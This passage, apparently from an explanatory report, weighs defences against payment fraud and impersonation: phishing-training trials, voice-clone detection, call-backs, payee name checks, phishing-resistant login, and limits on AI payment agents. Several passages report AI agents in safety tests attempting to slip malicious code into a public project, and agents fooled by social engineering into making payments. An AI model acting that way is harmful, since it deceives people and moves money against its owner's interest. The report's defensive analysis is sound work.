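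Failed attempts are also weak evidence that the danger is small, because a successful deception is less likely to be discovered. Peru's education ministry warned schools about the false order only two months later, after the Ukrainian embassy had asked about it. Anthropic took about as long to detect and report the homicide tip. It found its three earlier incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search old records, and AISI has begun scanning about 40,000 of its own past test samples. OpenAI can see only what people do with its own models, so an operator who used a rival's chatbot for the incriminating work would leave OpenAI little to find.

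Detection is partial, so there may be more cases, though not necessarily many. AISI reviewed all 122 runs, which makes its evidence more complete than most of the evidence here, and every serious attempt in those runs failed. AISI says that several attempts narrowly failed, and that this depended on people being vigilant, not on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

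## Defences that rely on people noticing the deception

Alert people kept AISI's agents from getting malicious code into a public project. Many employers try to make their staff equally alert, usually with an annual security course and simulated phishing emails. In embedded training, an employee who clicks the link in a simulated email lands on a page explaining the mistake. Some companies also put warnings above suspicious emails, or hope that staff or software will recognise a cloned voice.

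### Two large workplace trials

*Phishing in Organizations* describes an experiment in which researchers at ETH Zurich worked with a large company to test both training and warnings from July 2019 to October 2020. Each of 14,733 employees received eight simulated phishing emails. The company randomly chose half the employees to see a training page if they fell for one. It also divided employees into three groups that saw no warning, a short warning or a detailed warning above the emails.

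The training page seems to have made employees slightly easier to fool. Those in the training half took a dangerous action, such as entering a password, 2,730 times (about 4.6% of the emails sent), compared with 2,155 times (about 3.7%) in the other half. A specialist company had designed the page, but nobody had to read it. In a later survey, 43% of respondents who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe. The researchers suggest that a false sense of security might explain the result, although only 151 people completed the survey.

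Warnings worked much better. Employees took a dangerous action on about 7.6% of emails without a warning, 2.5% of those with a short warning and 2.3% of those with a detailed one, so explaining what was wrong with the email added little. But the company put these warnings only on simulated emails, so some employees may have learned that a warning meant a test. In ordinary use, harmless messages also trigger warnings, and people may start to ignore the warnings.

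Training did a little better at UC San Diego Health. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) followed 19,789 employees there through eight months of simulated phishing in 2023. The organisation randomly assigned them to five groups of about 3,900. Members of the control group saw only an error page if they clicked a phishing link. The other four groups saw training pages that were either static or interactive, and gave either general advice or advice about the email that had just fooled them.

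The average click rate across the ten emails in the trial was 13.8% in the control group and 12.0% in the training groups, a difference of about 1.7 percentage points before rounding. The table gives results for six of the emails.

| Subject of the email | Control group | Range across the four training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook account reset | 1.6% | 1.5% to 2.4% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
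| Enrolment for staff benefits | 9.0% | 6.7% to 7.0% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3% to 9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
| Change to holiday policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |

The choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did. An employer that sent the holiday email in January and the account-reset email in December would see its click rate fall by about 29 percentage points even if nobody had learned anything. Many earlier studies that reported large benefits from training had no control group to rule this out.

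### Why a significant effect can be too small to matter

The San Diego result is statistically significant (p < 0.001), meaning chance would very rarely produce a difference this large if training did nothing. But a trial with almost 20,000 people can detect very small effects, so significance doesn't show that the training is worth its cost.

Suppose an attacker emails 20 employees and needs only one of them to click. If each has a 13.8% chance of clicking, independently of the others, the attacker succeeds 95% of the time (1 − 0.862²⁰). Training that lowers each person's chance to 12.0% reduces the attacker's success rate only to 92%. When the attacker writes to one person, as in the Marlow fraud, training would prevent fewer than two successes per hundred attempts. Even that assumes that lessons about suspicious links also help people recognise a fraudulent request to change bank details,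 which the trial did not test.

The effect was small partly because most employees got very little training. Only people who clicked on an email saw the training page, more than half of the visits ended within ten seconds, and employees completed 24% of the sessions. Yet 56% of employees clicked on at least one email over the eight months, so many who avoided the early emails, and therefore received no training, fell for a later one.

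Mandatory training doesn't seem to solve the problem. UC San Diego Health required annual security training, and employees who had just completed it clicked on simulated phishing emails about as often as those who had last completed it more than a year earlier. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) compared about 12,000 employees of an American financial technology company who had completed mandatory training with 462 who had not yet had any. The trained employees clicked on 10.5% of simulated emails and the untrained ones on 9.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

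Their title is stronger than this result supports, because the control group was very small. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 2.1-point reduction in clicks to a 3.5-point increase, so it includes a benefit as large as the one at San Diego. There are also hints in the data that training helped with the most convincing emails, but the untrained group produced only about 45 clicks in total, too few to confirm this.

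Courses teach people about phishing, but those people may still fall for it. Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) combined 69 studies of security training and found that it improved knowledge and attitudes by about one standard deviation, a large effect. The estimated effect on behaviour was about a third as large, and its confidence interval included zero.

### What might make training work better

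The Zurich researchers tested a page that employees could ignore, so a stricter programme might do better. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) studied a stricter programme at 20 companies owned by the same European group. Employees who fell for a simulated email had to complete a short course before returning to their normal work. The share of emails that fooled somebody fell from 8.5% in January 2024 to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter.

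However, there was no untrained group, and the 31 emails each fooled between zero and 36% of recipients, so changes in the mix of emails could explain part of the fall. The researchers also report that about 70% of employees who fell for one email did not fall for another. But an average email fooled only about 5% of recipients, and someone who failed halfway through the year would have had about five emails left. At that rate, 77% of people would have avoided all five without any training. People who have failed once are probably easier to fool than average, so the course may still have helped, but the 70% figure can't show that it did.

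New employees provide slightly better evidence. During hiring periods they made up less than 10% of the workforce but accounted for about a quarter of the failures. They had less training than their colleagues, but they also knew less about what normal messages at the company looked like.

Interactive lessons look more promising than static pages. At San Diego, employees who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who saw one but didn't finish it. People who choose to finish a lesson may already be more careful, but finishing a static page brought no such benefit, which suggests that the interactive lesson itself helped. But Rozema and Davis found almost no difference between a group in which everyone completed interactive exercises and a group that only watched videos and took a quiz. The first group clicked on 10.4% of the emails and reported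 9.9%, while the second clicked on 10.6% and reported 9.5%.

Some of the benefit of training may come from reminding people that phishing exists. Ho and colleagues describe a 2024 follow-up by the Zurich group in which training slightly reduced failures, but no more than an email warning employees about the consequences of failing again. A 2026 trial, *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention*, tested a psychological exercise instead of a lesson. Of the people who received it, 14 of 32 clicked on a simulated phishing email, compared with 22 of 34 in the control group. The groups were too small to show whether the exercise worked.

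Teaching people what to do may help more than teaching them what to look for. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. It estimates that clicking on one email raised the chance of clicking on the next by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, after accounting for some people always being easier to fool. This effect largely disappeared when the email's training page encouraged employees to report suspicious messages, appealed to emotion or offered a rule of thumb. It grew slightly when the page showed the email with its warning signs marked. But each page went with a different email, so the emails might explain some of the differences.

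Staff can practise specific steps, such as pressing a report button or calling a supplier on a known number before changing its bank details. They didn't rehearse the call in any of these trials, although it would be more useful to Priya.

### Staff reports as an early warning

A company can tolerate some mistakes if other employees report an attack quickly enough. In the Zurich experiment, the company gave its email program a button for reporting suspicious messages. About 10% of the reports of simulated emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. From these figures, the researchers estimate that an attack on 100 employees would produce between 8 and 25 reports, probably including one in the first five minutes. They had to estimate this because they never sent the same email to everybody at once.

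Employees kept reporting suspicious emails throughout the 15 months, and those who received positive feedback reported more. Their reports were correct 68% of the time, or 79% if reports of spam count as correct. Software sorted most of them, leaving the IT department with about 1.5 decisions a day. In the last five months, the reports led the researchers to 252 real phishing campaigns containing 28,830 emails.

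Reports don't always arrive before somebody clicks. In Rozema and Davis's study, 17 simulated emails drew both clicks and reports. The first report came before the first click for nine of them, by a median of about half an hour. With so little warning, security staff would probably need software to remove the remaining copies automatically. Training did not significantly improve the timing, but 17 emails are too few to rule out an effect.

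Early warning works best when many people receive the same message. In the Marlow fraud, only Priya receives it, so there may be no colleague to report it before she pays. The defendants in Manhattan allegedly targeted thousands of companies, but an employee who reported the approach internally would have protected only one company unless companies shared their reports.

### Recognising cloned voices and faces

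People are bad at recognising a cloned voice, even when they are listening for one. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) cloned the voices of 220 people using ElevenLabs software and two recordings of each person. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether both came from the same person. When one clip was real and the other was its clone, listeners said yes about 80% of the time. They rarely said yes to clips of two different people with similar voices, so they weren't agreeing with every pair.

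Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They identified 61% of the clones, where guessing would have identified 50%, and wrongly called about a third of the real voices artificial. If Priya hung up whenever a caller sounded artificial, she would hang up on many real suppliers.

These listeners gave the voices their full attention, while somebody answering a call at work might not think about the voice at all. But the clips averaged only about five seconds, and listeners did better with longer and unscripted speech. Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions. That may help less against newer systems that can improvise, and it wouldn't expose a human impostor such as the supposed lawyer in the Manhattan case.

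The listeners did not know the speakers, whereas Priya has worked with Tom for six years. Familiarity might help her notice a wrong accent or an unusual greeting. Barrington and colleagues cite a study in which people identified fabricated videos of political speeches at least 80% of the time, and most viewers would have been familiar with the politicians. But famous politicians have distinctive styles and well-known opinions, so the result may not apply to a supplier's bookkeeper.

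Practice seems to help only a little. Nautilus reports that participants in a 2023 experiment improved by less than 4% after hearing examples of fake voices, and that replaying the clips did not help. Listeners may also rely on the wrong clues. In the cloning experiments, they mentioned background noise 79 times, but the researchers found no evidence that the noise affected their accuracy.

More recent research is mixed. Queen Mary University of London's *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices* reports that voice clones sounded as realistic as human recordings. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) found that people could still tell real faces and voices from AI-generated ones better than chance. These results are compatible because realism and correct identification are different measures,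 and people who do better than chance can still make many mistakes. Barrington and colleagues report that in earlier work, people did no better than chance at judging whether a portrait was real, and in some studies only slightly better with videos of people talking.

### Automated detectors

Software can find traces in a recording that people don't hear, and Barrington and colleagues say that forensic methods outperform people at distinguishing some features of real and artificial voices. But most of these methods analyse a recording after the call, when the victim may already have paid. Checking calls live would require giving software access to private conversations. Farid, one of the three researchers, co-founded a company that develops detection techniques, so he has little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of detection.

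A developer's own accuracy figure may also poorly predict how a detector performs on a real call. Developers train detectors on examples from known voice generators, and a new generator may leave different traces. A telephone line removes some of the sound, and compression or office noise can hide the remaining traces. A useful test would therefore include poor-quality recordings and generators new to the detector, and someone other than the seller would run it.

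Even an accurate detector would produce many false alarms, because few calls are fraudulent. If one call in 10,000 used a cloned voice, a detector that caught 95% of clones and wrongly flagged 1% of real voices would raise about 100 false alarms for every clone it caught. Staff would probably learn to dismiss the alarms, and they might trust unflagged callers more than before.

AI companies could make detection easier by adding watermarks, inaudible signals that identify a voice as artificial, but criminals could switch to a voice generator that does not add them. Knowing whether a voice is artificial also does not establish whether a call is fraudulent, because some honest companies use AI systems to make calls and many criminals still speak for themselves.

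### When the account or the colleague is real

If Dana rang Priya to say that Marlow had changed banks, the voice would be real, so even a perfect detector would not flag it. Similarly, a message from Tom's hijacked mailbox comes from his real account. Priya could recognise both the voice and the address correctly and still send the money to a thief.

Common advice about spotting phishing is therefore of little use to her. Odd wording may expose a stranger, but an attacker in Tom's mailbox can have a language model copy his style from years of messages. If Dana passes on the request, her covering note will sound like her because she wrote it. Checking for visual flaws is no more helpful, since the email comes from Tom's real account and the attacker can copy a genuine invoice.

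Urgency is also a weak clue, even in ordinary phishing. In their year of simulated phishing emails, Tóth and colleagues found no meaningful link between urgency or authority and whether an email fooled someone. Emails that appealed to people's helpfulness or seemed to come from inside the company worked slightly better. The Marlow attacker doesn't need to hurry Priya, because she already plans to pay on Friday.

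Lists of warning signs could do harm if people conclude that a message with none of these signs is safe. No trial has shown this directly, but two findings are consistent with it. Many employees in the Zurich survey said the training page had made them feel safe, and marking the warning signs on an email slightly increased repeat clicking.

People can still stop these frauds earlier if they notice the deception. Tom might notice the fake login page before typing his password, and Dana might question the first message before forwarding it. But Tom works for Marlow, so the furniture maker can't train him or put warnings on his email. By the time the request reaches Priya, the clearest sign of danger is that it would change where the money goes, which she can see even if the sender is genuine.

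## Defences that check through a separate channel or limit one person's authority

The furniture maker can require staff to confirm any change in a supplier's bank details with the supplier before paying the new account, however genuine the request looks. Other defences make it harder for an attacker to pose as Tom or get into his mailbox, or limit how much money one deceived person can send.

| Defence | Impersonation | Takeover | Enlistment |
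|---|---|---|---|
| Calling back on a number already held | Works | Works unless the attacker also controls the phone | Works if Priya calls Marlow, not Dana |
| Agreed code word | Works while the word stays secret | Fails if the word is in the mailbox | Fails if Dana gives it honestly |
| Two-person approval | Works if the second person checks separately | Same | Same |
| Payment delay | Works only if somebody uses the time to check | Same | Same |
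| Check that payee name and account match | Warns of a mismatch, which the payer can ignore | Same | Same |
| Sender authentication (SPF, DKIM, DMARC) | Stops exact copies of an address, not lookalikes | Fails | Fails |
| Phishing-resistant sign-in | No effect | Stops logins with stolen passwords | No effect |
| Strict help-desk resets | Stops an impostor who asks for a reset | Stops takeovers that need a reset | No effect |

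Call-backs, second approvers and payee checks can work against all three routes because they test the payment, whoever sent the request.

### Calling back on a number already held

The simplest independent check is a phone call. Priya takes Marlow's number from the original contract, rings Tom and asks whether Marlow has changed banks. An attacker who is using a lookalike address or has hijacked Tom's mailbox doesn't receive that call. Priya should ring Marlow even if the request came through Dana.

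The phone number needs as much protection as the bank details. If a single email can change the number in the supplier file, an attacker can change the number in March and the bank account in April, and Priya's call will reach the attacker. The call also fails if somebody has also deceived Tom, or if the attacker has diverted the real phone, which is in effect what the accomplices did in the hardest SEA tests.

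Official and commercial advice strongly favours this kind of check. JPMorganChase's *AI is making social engineering easier than ever* (2026) tells staff to confirm unusual requests through "a separate trusted communication channel", and calls slowing down, verifying and reporting the most effective defence, but offers no measurements. The case for calling back rests on reasoning and on individual frauds, such as the one at Arup, which the employee discovered by contacting head office. A company could measure the effect by sending its accounts staff simulated changes of bank details and counting how many rang the number on file, which would reveal more about payment fraud than a click rate does.

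Criminals often ring bank customers and pose as bank staff. In Britain, the Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week* advises customers to hang up and contact the bank on its public number, or by dialling 159. French authorities want to study a similar single number. Banque de France's *Rapport annuel de l’Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement 2025* (2026) also encourages banks to show a notice in their mobile app whenever a genuine call is in progress. A customer who sees no notice should suspect the caller. Customers then don't have to hang up to check a call, but they may overlook a missing notice more easily than a visible warning, and a fluent impostor can invent a reason for its absence.

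France has also made it harder for callers to display a bank's real number. According to Banque de France's *À l’occasion de son dixième anniversaire, l’Observatoire salue la maîtrise globale* (2026), this has forced fraudsters to use ordinary mobile numbers, which customers can recognise more easily. Yet losses from frauds that manipulate the payer rose by 34% in 2025 to €516 million, and the false bank adviser was the most common form. Losses might have risen further without the change, but many victims evidently believe the caller even without seeing the bank's number.

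Two people can agree on a code word in person, and either can ask for it when a call seems odd. An attacker with a cloned voice would still need to know the word. However, the word gives no protection if Tom once put it in an email that a hijacker can read, and anyone who hears it on a call can use it again. It also doesn't help with enlistment, because Dana would give the right word and mean what she said. Code words suit families and small teams better than a firm with 200 suppliers, because a small group can keep the word secret and change it after use.

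### When two checks share a weakness

A second check helps only as far as it catches frauds that the first one missed. The chance that both fail is:

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

Suppose that fraudsters send 1,000 false changes of bank details, and that the clerks who receive them miss 10%. The table compares what different second checks would add. All the numbers are invented.

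| Second check | First fails | Second fails after the first has | Both fail | Frauds paid per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to a number on file | 10% | 10% | 1% | 10 |
| Manager who usually trusts the clerk | 10% | 60% | 6% | 60 |
| Call to a number in the fraudulent message | 10% | 100% | 10% | 100 |
| Trusting manager, and a clerk who relies on the manager | 20% | 60% | 12% | 120 |

Calling the number on file reduces successful frauds from 100 to 10 if the call is independent of the clerk's judgement. If the clerk instead rings a number supplied in the fraudulent message, the attacker answers and confirms the story every time, so the call prevents none of the frauds. The fake lawyers in the alleged Manhattan scheme were a second check of this kind.

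A useless call can also do some harm, because Priya would be more confident after making it, and if a colleague raised a doubt, she would say truthfully that she had rung Marlow.

Real checks usually fall between the 1% and the 10%. Many offices now run their phones through the same account as their email, so an attacker who has Tom's password may be able to answer his desk phone too. A call to Marlow's switchboard or to the mobile of someone Priya has met would be a more independent check. To judge how independent two checks are, the firm can ask what one attacker would need to control to defeat both.

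### A second approver and a waiting period

In two-person approval, one employee enters a payment and another has to approve it before the bank sends it. The New York investment firm kept its $2.85 million because its operations department stopped the transfer. It isn't clear from press reports what the department noticed, but the case shows why it helps to have someone outside the conversation who can block a payment.

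A second approver adds less protection if they see only what the first one saw. Priya's manager opens the payment and finds Marlow's name, the usual amount and a genuine invoice. The manager approves it because Priya has handled the account for six years. The attacker has used the manager's trust in Priya without ever contacting the manager.

Priya may also be less careful because she knows someone else will check. In the last row of the table, her miss rate doubles to 20%, and the firm pays more frauds than it would if she worked alone. The effect might be smaller in a real firm, but the example shows why two signatures aren't automatically safer than one.

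A firm can avoid this by giving the two people different things to check. The payment system could show the manager that the account is new, and the manager could ring Marlow before approving the payment. Managers should also approve payments in the bank's own system rather than by email, because otherwise an attacker who has hijacked a manager's mailbox can approve the fraud too.

Delaying a payment gives people time to discover the deception, but they have to use that time to check the request. In the Marlow fraud, a three-day wait would achieve nothing unless somebody rang Marlow during it. A delay is more useful against a fraud that depends on panic or on keeping the victim on the phone, because the pressure may fade once the call ends.

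Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours beyond the normal deadline if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Some have specialist staff talk to the customer in the meantime. Bank staff call this "breaking the spell", according to Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), a study commissioned by the Payment Systems Regulator. One payment firm told the evaluators that its losses were around half what it had forecast after it introduced holds, new detection models and clearer warnings. This figure does not show how much the holds contributed, because it relies on the firm's own forecast and combines the effects of all three changes. The evaluation also did not cover the law on delayed payments, according to a presentation by Frontier Economics.

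Getting money back afterwards is much harder. In the same evaluation, sending banks recovered only 16% of the value of claims that qualified for reimbursement. The time to recall a payment is also getting shorter in Europe. The European Payments Council's *EPC Update on Payment Schemes and VOP* (2026) shows that 35.6% of euro transfers in the first quarter of 2026 were instant payments, which normally arrive within seconds.

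### Checking the name on the account

Until recently, most banks sent a transfer to whatever account number the payer entered and ignored the name. A fraudster could ask Priya to pay "Marlow Timber" and give her a stranger's account number. Name checks close this gap. Kirchmann explains in *Verification of Payee* that the payer's bank sends the name and account number to the payee's bank before the payment. The payee's bank compares them with its records, and the payer sees whether they match.

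The result is only advice, however. Cazenave and Hollette note in *Verification of Payee* that the payer uses it to decide whether to approve the transfer. If an email from Tom's real address has already explained that the new account is in a parent company's name, Priya may expect the mismatch and approve the transfer.

Britain has the best measurements of how name checks affect payment fraud. Its scheme, Confirmation of Payee, began with the six largest banking groups in 2020. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022) examined payments that those groups' customers had sent to fraudsters, and compared receiving banks that offered the check with those that didn't. It included only frauds that a name check might prevent, such as false invoices and impersonation of chief executives. The table shows the estimated effect since the third quarter of 2020.

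| Compared with the third quarter of 2020 | Effect on value of fraud | Effect on number of frauds |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2021 | −10% | −35% |
| Fourth quarter of 2021 | −17% | −43% |
| First quarter of 2022 | −16% | −21% |
| Second quarter of 2022 | No discernible effect | No discernible effect |

The number of frauds fell by more than their total value, which suggests that the check mainly stopped smaller frauds and may do less to protect a firm from a fraudulent £40,000 invoice.

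These figures probably overstate the reduction in total fraud. If criminals moved their accounts to banks without the check, fraud would fall at banks with the check and rise at the others, so the comparison would show a benefit even if victims lost just as much overall. The regulator saw some evidence of this. Payment firms without the check handled less than 5% of transactions by value but received 15% to 20% of the relevant fraud.

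It is less clear why the effect had disappeared by the middle of 2022. Several payment firms told the regulator that criminals had learned to persuade customers to ignore the warning. The comparison may also have become less reliable as fewer firms remained outside the scheme. Either way, the results fell well short of the regulator's original forecast that the check would prevent around £150 million of losses a year. Which?, a British consumer organisation, cited that forecast in 2022. It blamed the gaps in coverage and supported extending the scheme to about 400 more firms.

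The regulator did extend it, although its estimates of the benefits and costs were close. It expected the extension to prevent between £6.5 million and £19 million of fraud a year and to cost payment firms about £20 million. It argued that the true benefit would be larger because criminals would have fewer alternatives. One company told it that near-universal checks in another European country had reduced fraud by more than three quarters, but the regulator cautioned that the reduction in Britain might be smaller.

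More than 99% of payments through Faster Payments, Britain's main system for instant transfers, are now covered, and banks carry out over two million checks a day. The Payment Systems Regulator calls the scheme a "significant success story". Its evidence is mostly figures on coverage and use, which don't measure how much fraud the checks prevent.

British fraud of this type has fallen since then, but another policy may explain the fall. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse many people tricked into sending money by transfer, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. Frontier Economics found that monthly losses were about 21% lower in the year after the rule took effect than in 2023, and attributed much of the fall to the rule. It thought name checks had probably had most of their effect before 2023.

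The evaluators had no comparison group, because the rule applied to every bank at once. Part of their evidence was that the firms with the highest fraud rates improved most. The five with the worst rates of incoming fraud reduced them by 52% to 94%. Unusually high rates tend to fall towards the average anyway, which weakens this evidence. Some of the fraud may also have moved abroad, where the rule doesn't apply. Losses on international transfers from personal accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. The rule covers individuals, charities and very small businesses, so a firm with its own purchasing and accounts staff may get nothing back.

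The European Union has required name checks on euro transfers since 9 October 2025, initially in the countries that use the euro. By April 2026, 2,768 payment providers had joined the scheme, according to the European Payments Council. There is still little evidence of how the checks affect fraud. An industry statement republished by nocash.ro about three months after the launch said it was "still too early" to measure any reduction. French fraud figures for 2025 include only twelve weeks of the new checks, so the rise in manipulation fraud that year doesn't show that the checks failed.

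A survey in Latvia is more encouraging. Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* reports that 68% of the population had noticed the new check, and that half of those people said such checks had helped prevent an incorrect transfer. Many of these transfers were probably typing mistakes, which are useful to prevent, but the survey doesn't measure how many thefts the check stopped.

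Recipient checks also have gaps that matter to businesses. The EU rule lets business customers opt out when they submit many payments in one file, which is how many accounts departments pay their suppliers. Payments between countries with different systems may get no check. PYMNTS's *Europe's Payee Checks Set the Pace as US Plans Take Shape* (2026) notes that checking the recipient still depends on systems built country by country. The European Payments Council has consulted on opening its scheme to transfers in other currencies and to providers outside the European Economic Area, but the next version isn't due to take effect until November 2027.

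### Protecting the address, the login and the reset

SPF, DKIM and DMARC, the checks on a sender's domain, stop forgeries of Marlow's exact address only if both firms set them up properly. Marlow has to publish a DMARC policy of quarantining or rejecting such messages, and the furniture maker's mail system has to act on it. Many organisations begin with a policy that only requests reports, under which forged messages can still arrive.

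Preventing account takeovers requires stronger login protection. Banque de France observes that many digital services still rely on a username and password alone, which makes it easy for fraudsters to get into email accounts. Adding a code sent by text message helps, but fraudsters can also collect the code through a fake login page and pass it to the real site within seconds.

Phishing-resistant sign-in uses passkeys or physical security keys, so there is no code for a victim to give away. When a user registers, their device creates a pair of linked keys. The website keeps the public key, and the user keeps the private one. At each login, the site sends a new challenge, which the device signs with the private key. The browser includes the site's address in what the device signs, so a signature obtained by a fake page won't work on the real site, even if the user doesn't notice that the address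 is wrong.

Google reported in 2019 that text-message codes blocked 96% of bulk phishing attacks on its users and 76% of targeted ones. No user who relied only on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing during its study. The comparison isn't a fair one, because people who choose security keys are probably more careful than others, and Google sells such keys.

In 2022, criminals sent at least 76 employees of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, text messages with a link to a fake login page. Three entered their passwords, but the attackers couldn't log in because Cloudflare also required a physical key. Twilio, a communications company, faced a similar attack at about the same time and disclosed that the criminals had used employees' stolen passwords to reach customer data. These are the companies' own accounts, but they are consistent with the purpose of physical keys, which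 is to stop someone who has only a stolen password from logging in.

A strong login doesn't protect someone like Priya, who would pass every identity check and then pay the thief because she believed a lie. EU rules require customers to prove their identity in two ways for most online payments. The European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) found that this still works against the frauds it was designed to stop. But total fraud rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, and manipulation of payers is increasing. ABBL, which represents banks in Luxembourg, says manipulation now accounts for most fraudulent credit transfers by value.

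Attackers can also get round a strong login by asking someone to reset it, as the Clorox caller allegedly did. Under a strict reset rule, the help desk ends the call, then either rings the employee on a number from personnel records or asks the manager to speak to the employee and confirm the request. It does not reset both a password and the second proof of identity in the same conversation, and it alerts the account's owner through the old contact details before accepting new ones. For an account with wide access, it might require a meeting in person.

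An employee who really has lost their phone is a difficult case, because the help desk can't reach them at the number on file. Banks face the same problem when a customer wants to register a new device, and Banque de France suggests they might add a short video recording to the usual checks. Video was a stronger safeguard before criminals could imitate faces, and having a manager who knows the employee confirm their identity may now work better. These reset rules are recommendations drawn from incidents. Their effect is harder to measure than a security key's because it depends on what help-desk staff do under pressure.

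### What an AI agent needs

An agent that handles payments could carry out the same checks as Priya. In the SEA tests, however, agents usually didn't verify suspicious claims, even though they had the tools and instructions to do so. It is safer to put the important limits in software that the agent can't override, such as the bank's payment system.

Other people need proof of which owner an agent represents. When the furniture maker's agent writes to Marlow, it could present a digital certificate that names the company, lists what the agent may do and expires after a few months. Marlow's system would check the signature against a key it already held. This would have exposed a stranger who had only copied the agent's name. But a deceived agent still holds a valid certificate, so the check has the same limit as the signature on an email. The agent also needs a reliable way to recognise its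 owner, which Ash lacked when it accepted a Discord display name as proof of identity.

Permissions should be narrow, and the owner should be able to withdraw them. In Shapira and colleagues' setup, an owner could grant access service by service, for example by letting an agent read a calendar but not change it. However, the agents also had unrestricted control of their own machines and could rewrite their own instructions, so someone posing as the owner could do great damage. An accounts agent could work with much less access. It needs to read invoices and prepare payments to accounts already on file, but not to add an account or change a supplier's phone number. Priya should be able to cancel its access directly at the bank, because an agent under an attacker's influence may not stop when told to.

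Spending limits reduce the loss when other defences fail. A limit on each payment isn't enough, because the SEA attackers often began with a small request and built up. One agent in those tests sent $6,550 in six payments. A total limit of $1,000 a day would have capped the first day's loss at that amount, whatever the agent believed about the hospital. He and colleagues gave agents their own daily allowance of $100,000 in one group of tasks. A low limit wouldn't suit Marlow's £40,000 bill, but the furniture maker could set a high limit for accounts it has paid for years and a limit of zero for new ones.

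The owner has to confirm any payment above the limit. The bank must send the request straight to her phone rather than through the agent, whose summary may repeat false bank details. The request should show the payee, the account number, the amount and the result of the name check. European rules already require something similar for many online payments. The customer must be shown the amount and the payee, and the approval is valid only for that amount and payee. This protection fails if the agent can read the inbox where the approval code arrives, because it could then approve its own payment.

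Agents can't yet reliably judge when to ask a person. Shapira and colleagues place their agents at level 2 on an autonomy scale from 0 to 5. An agent at that level can carry out well-defined tasks, but it doesn't reliably recognise when a situation is beyond it and hand over to a person. A fixed rule such as "any new account needs confirmation" doesn't require that judgement.

Standards for these defences are at an early stage. In February 2026, NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which names agent identity, authorisation and security as priorities. These priorities fit the problems in Shapira and colleagues' study, but they don't give buyers a test to apply to a product.

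Payment companies have moved in a similar direction. He and colleagues mention Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay, both announced in 2025 to let agents pay on a user's behalf. These schemes replace the card number with a token, a substitute that the network can tie to a particular agent and restrict. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, also from 2025, adds signed records of what the user has authorised. These could help show who approved a purchase, and the restrictions on tokens could limit a theft. Both measures would give less protection against the Marlow fraud. Firms usually pay large supplier invoices by bank transfer, which card tokens don't cover, and if Priya signed an approval containing the attacker's account number, her signature would still be valid.

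### Delay, exceptions and approval fatigue

Calling suppliers costs very little if a firm does it only to confirm changes in payment details. If the furniture maker handles 60 such changes a year and each call takes 15 minutes, the calls take 15 hours and cost £375 at £25 an hour. Preventing one £40,000 theft would cover that cost for more than 100 years. Delay is a bigger drawback, because Tom may be on holiday when a real change needs confirming, leaving Marlow waiting for its money. Frontier Economics found that stronger bank controls had added some friction for customers but saw little evidence of serious wider harm.

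Staff skip checks that slow them down without benefiting them. A help-desk worker whose employer counts calls per hour has a reason not to phone the manager to confirm a request, and skipping that call almost always does no harm. Clorox alleges that its contractor's agents didn't use the identity checks they had. A firm can reduce the temptation by having its software block a reset or a new payee until someone records who confirmed the request and on what phone number. Staff can still enter a false record, but they would have to lie deliberately rather than just skip a step out of impatience.

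Senior executives who are used to getting things done by phone may resent being called back, and employees learn to make exceptions for them. An impostor posing as an executive then gets the same exceptions, because employees can't tell who is really calling. The callback rule has to apply most strictly to the chief executive, who needs to tell employees this before an urgent call comes.

Too many requests for approval can also defeat the purpose. Suppose the furniture maker's agent makes 10,000 payments a year, two of them fraudulent. If Priya has to confirm every payment, she will see 5,000 requests for each fraud and will soon approve them without reading. If she confirms only payments to new or changed accounts, she might see 60 a year. Those would include both frauds, because a thief needs the money to go to an account the business hasn't paid before, so one request in 30 would be fraudulent.
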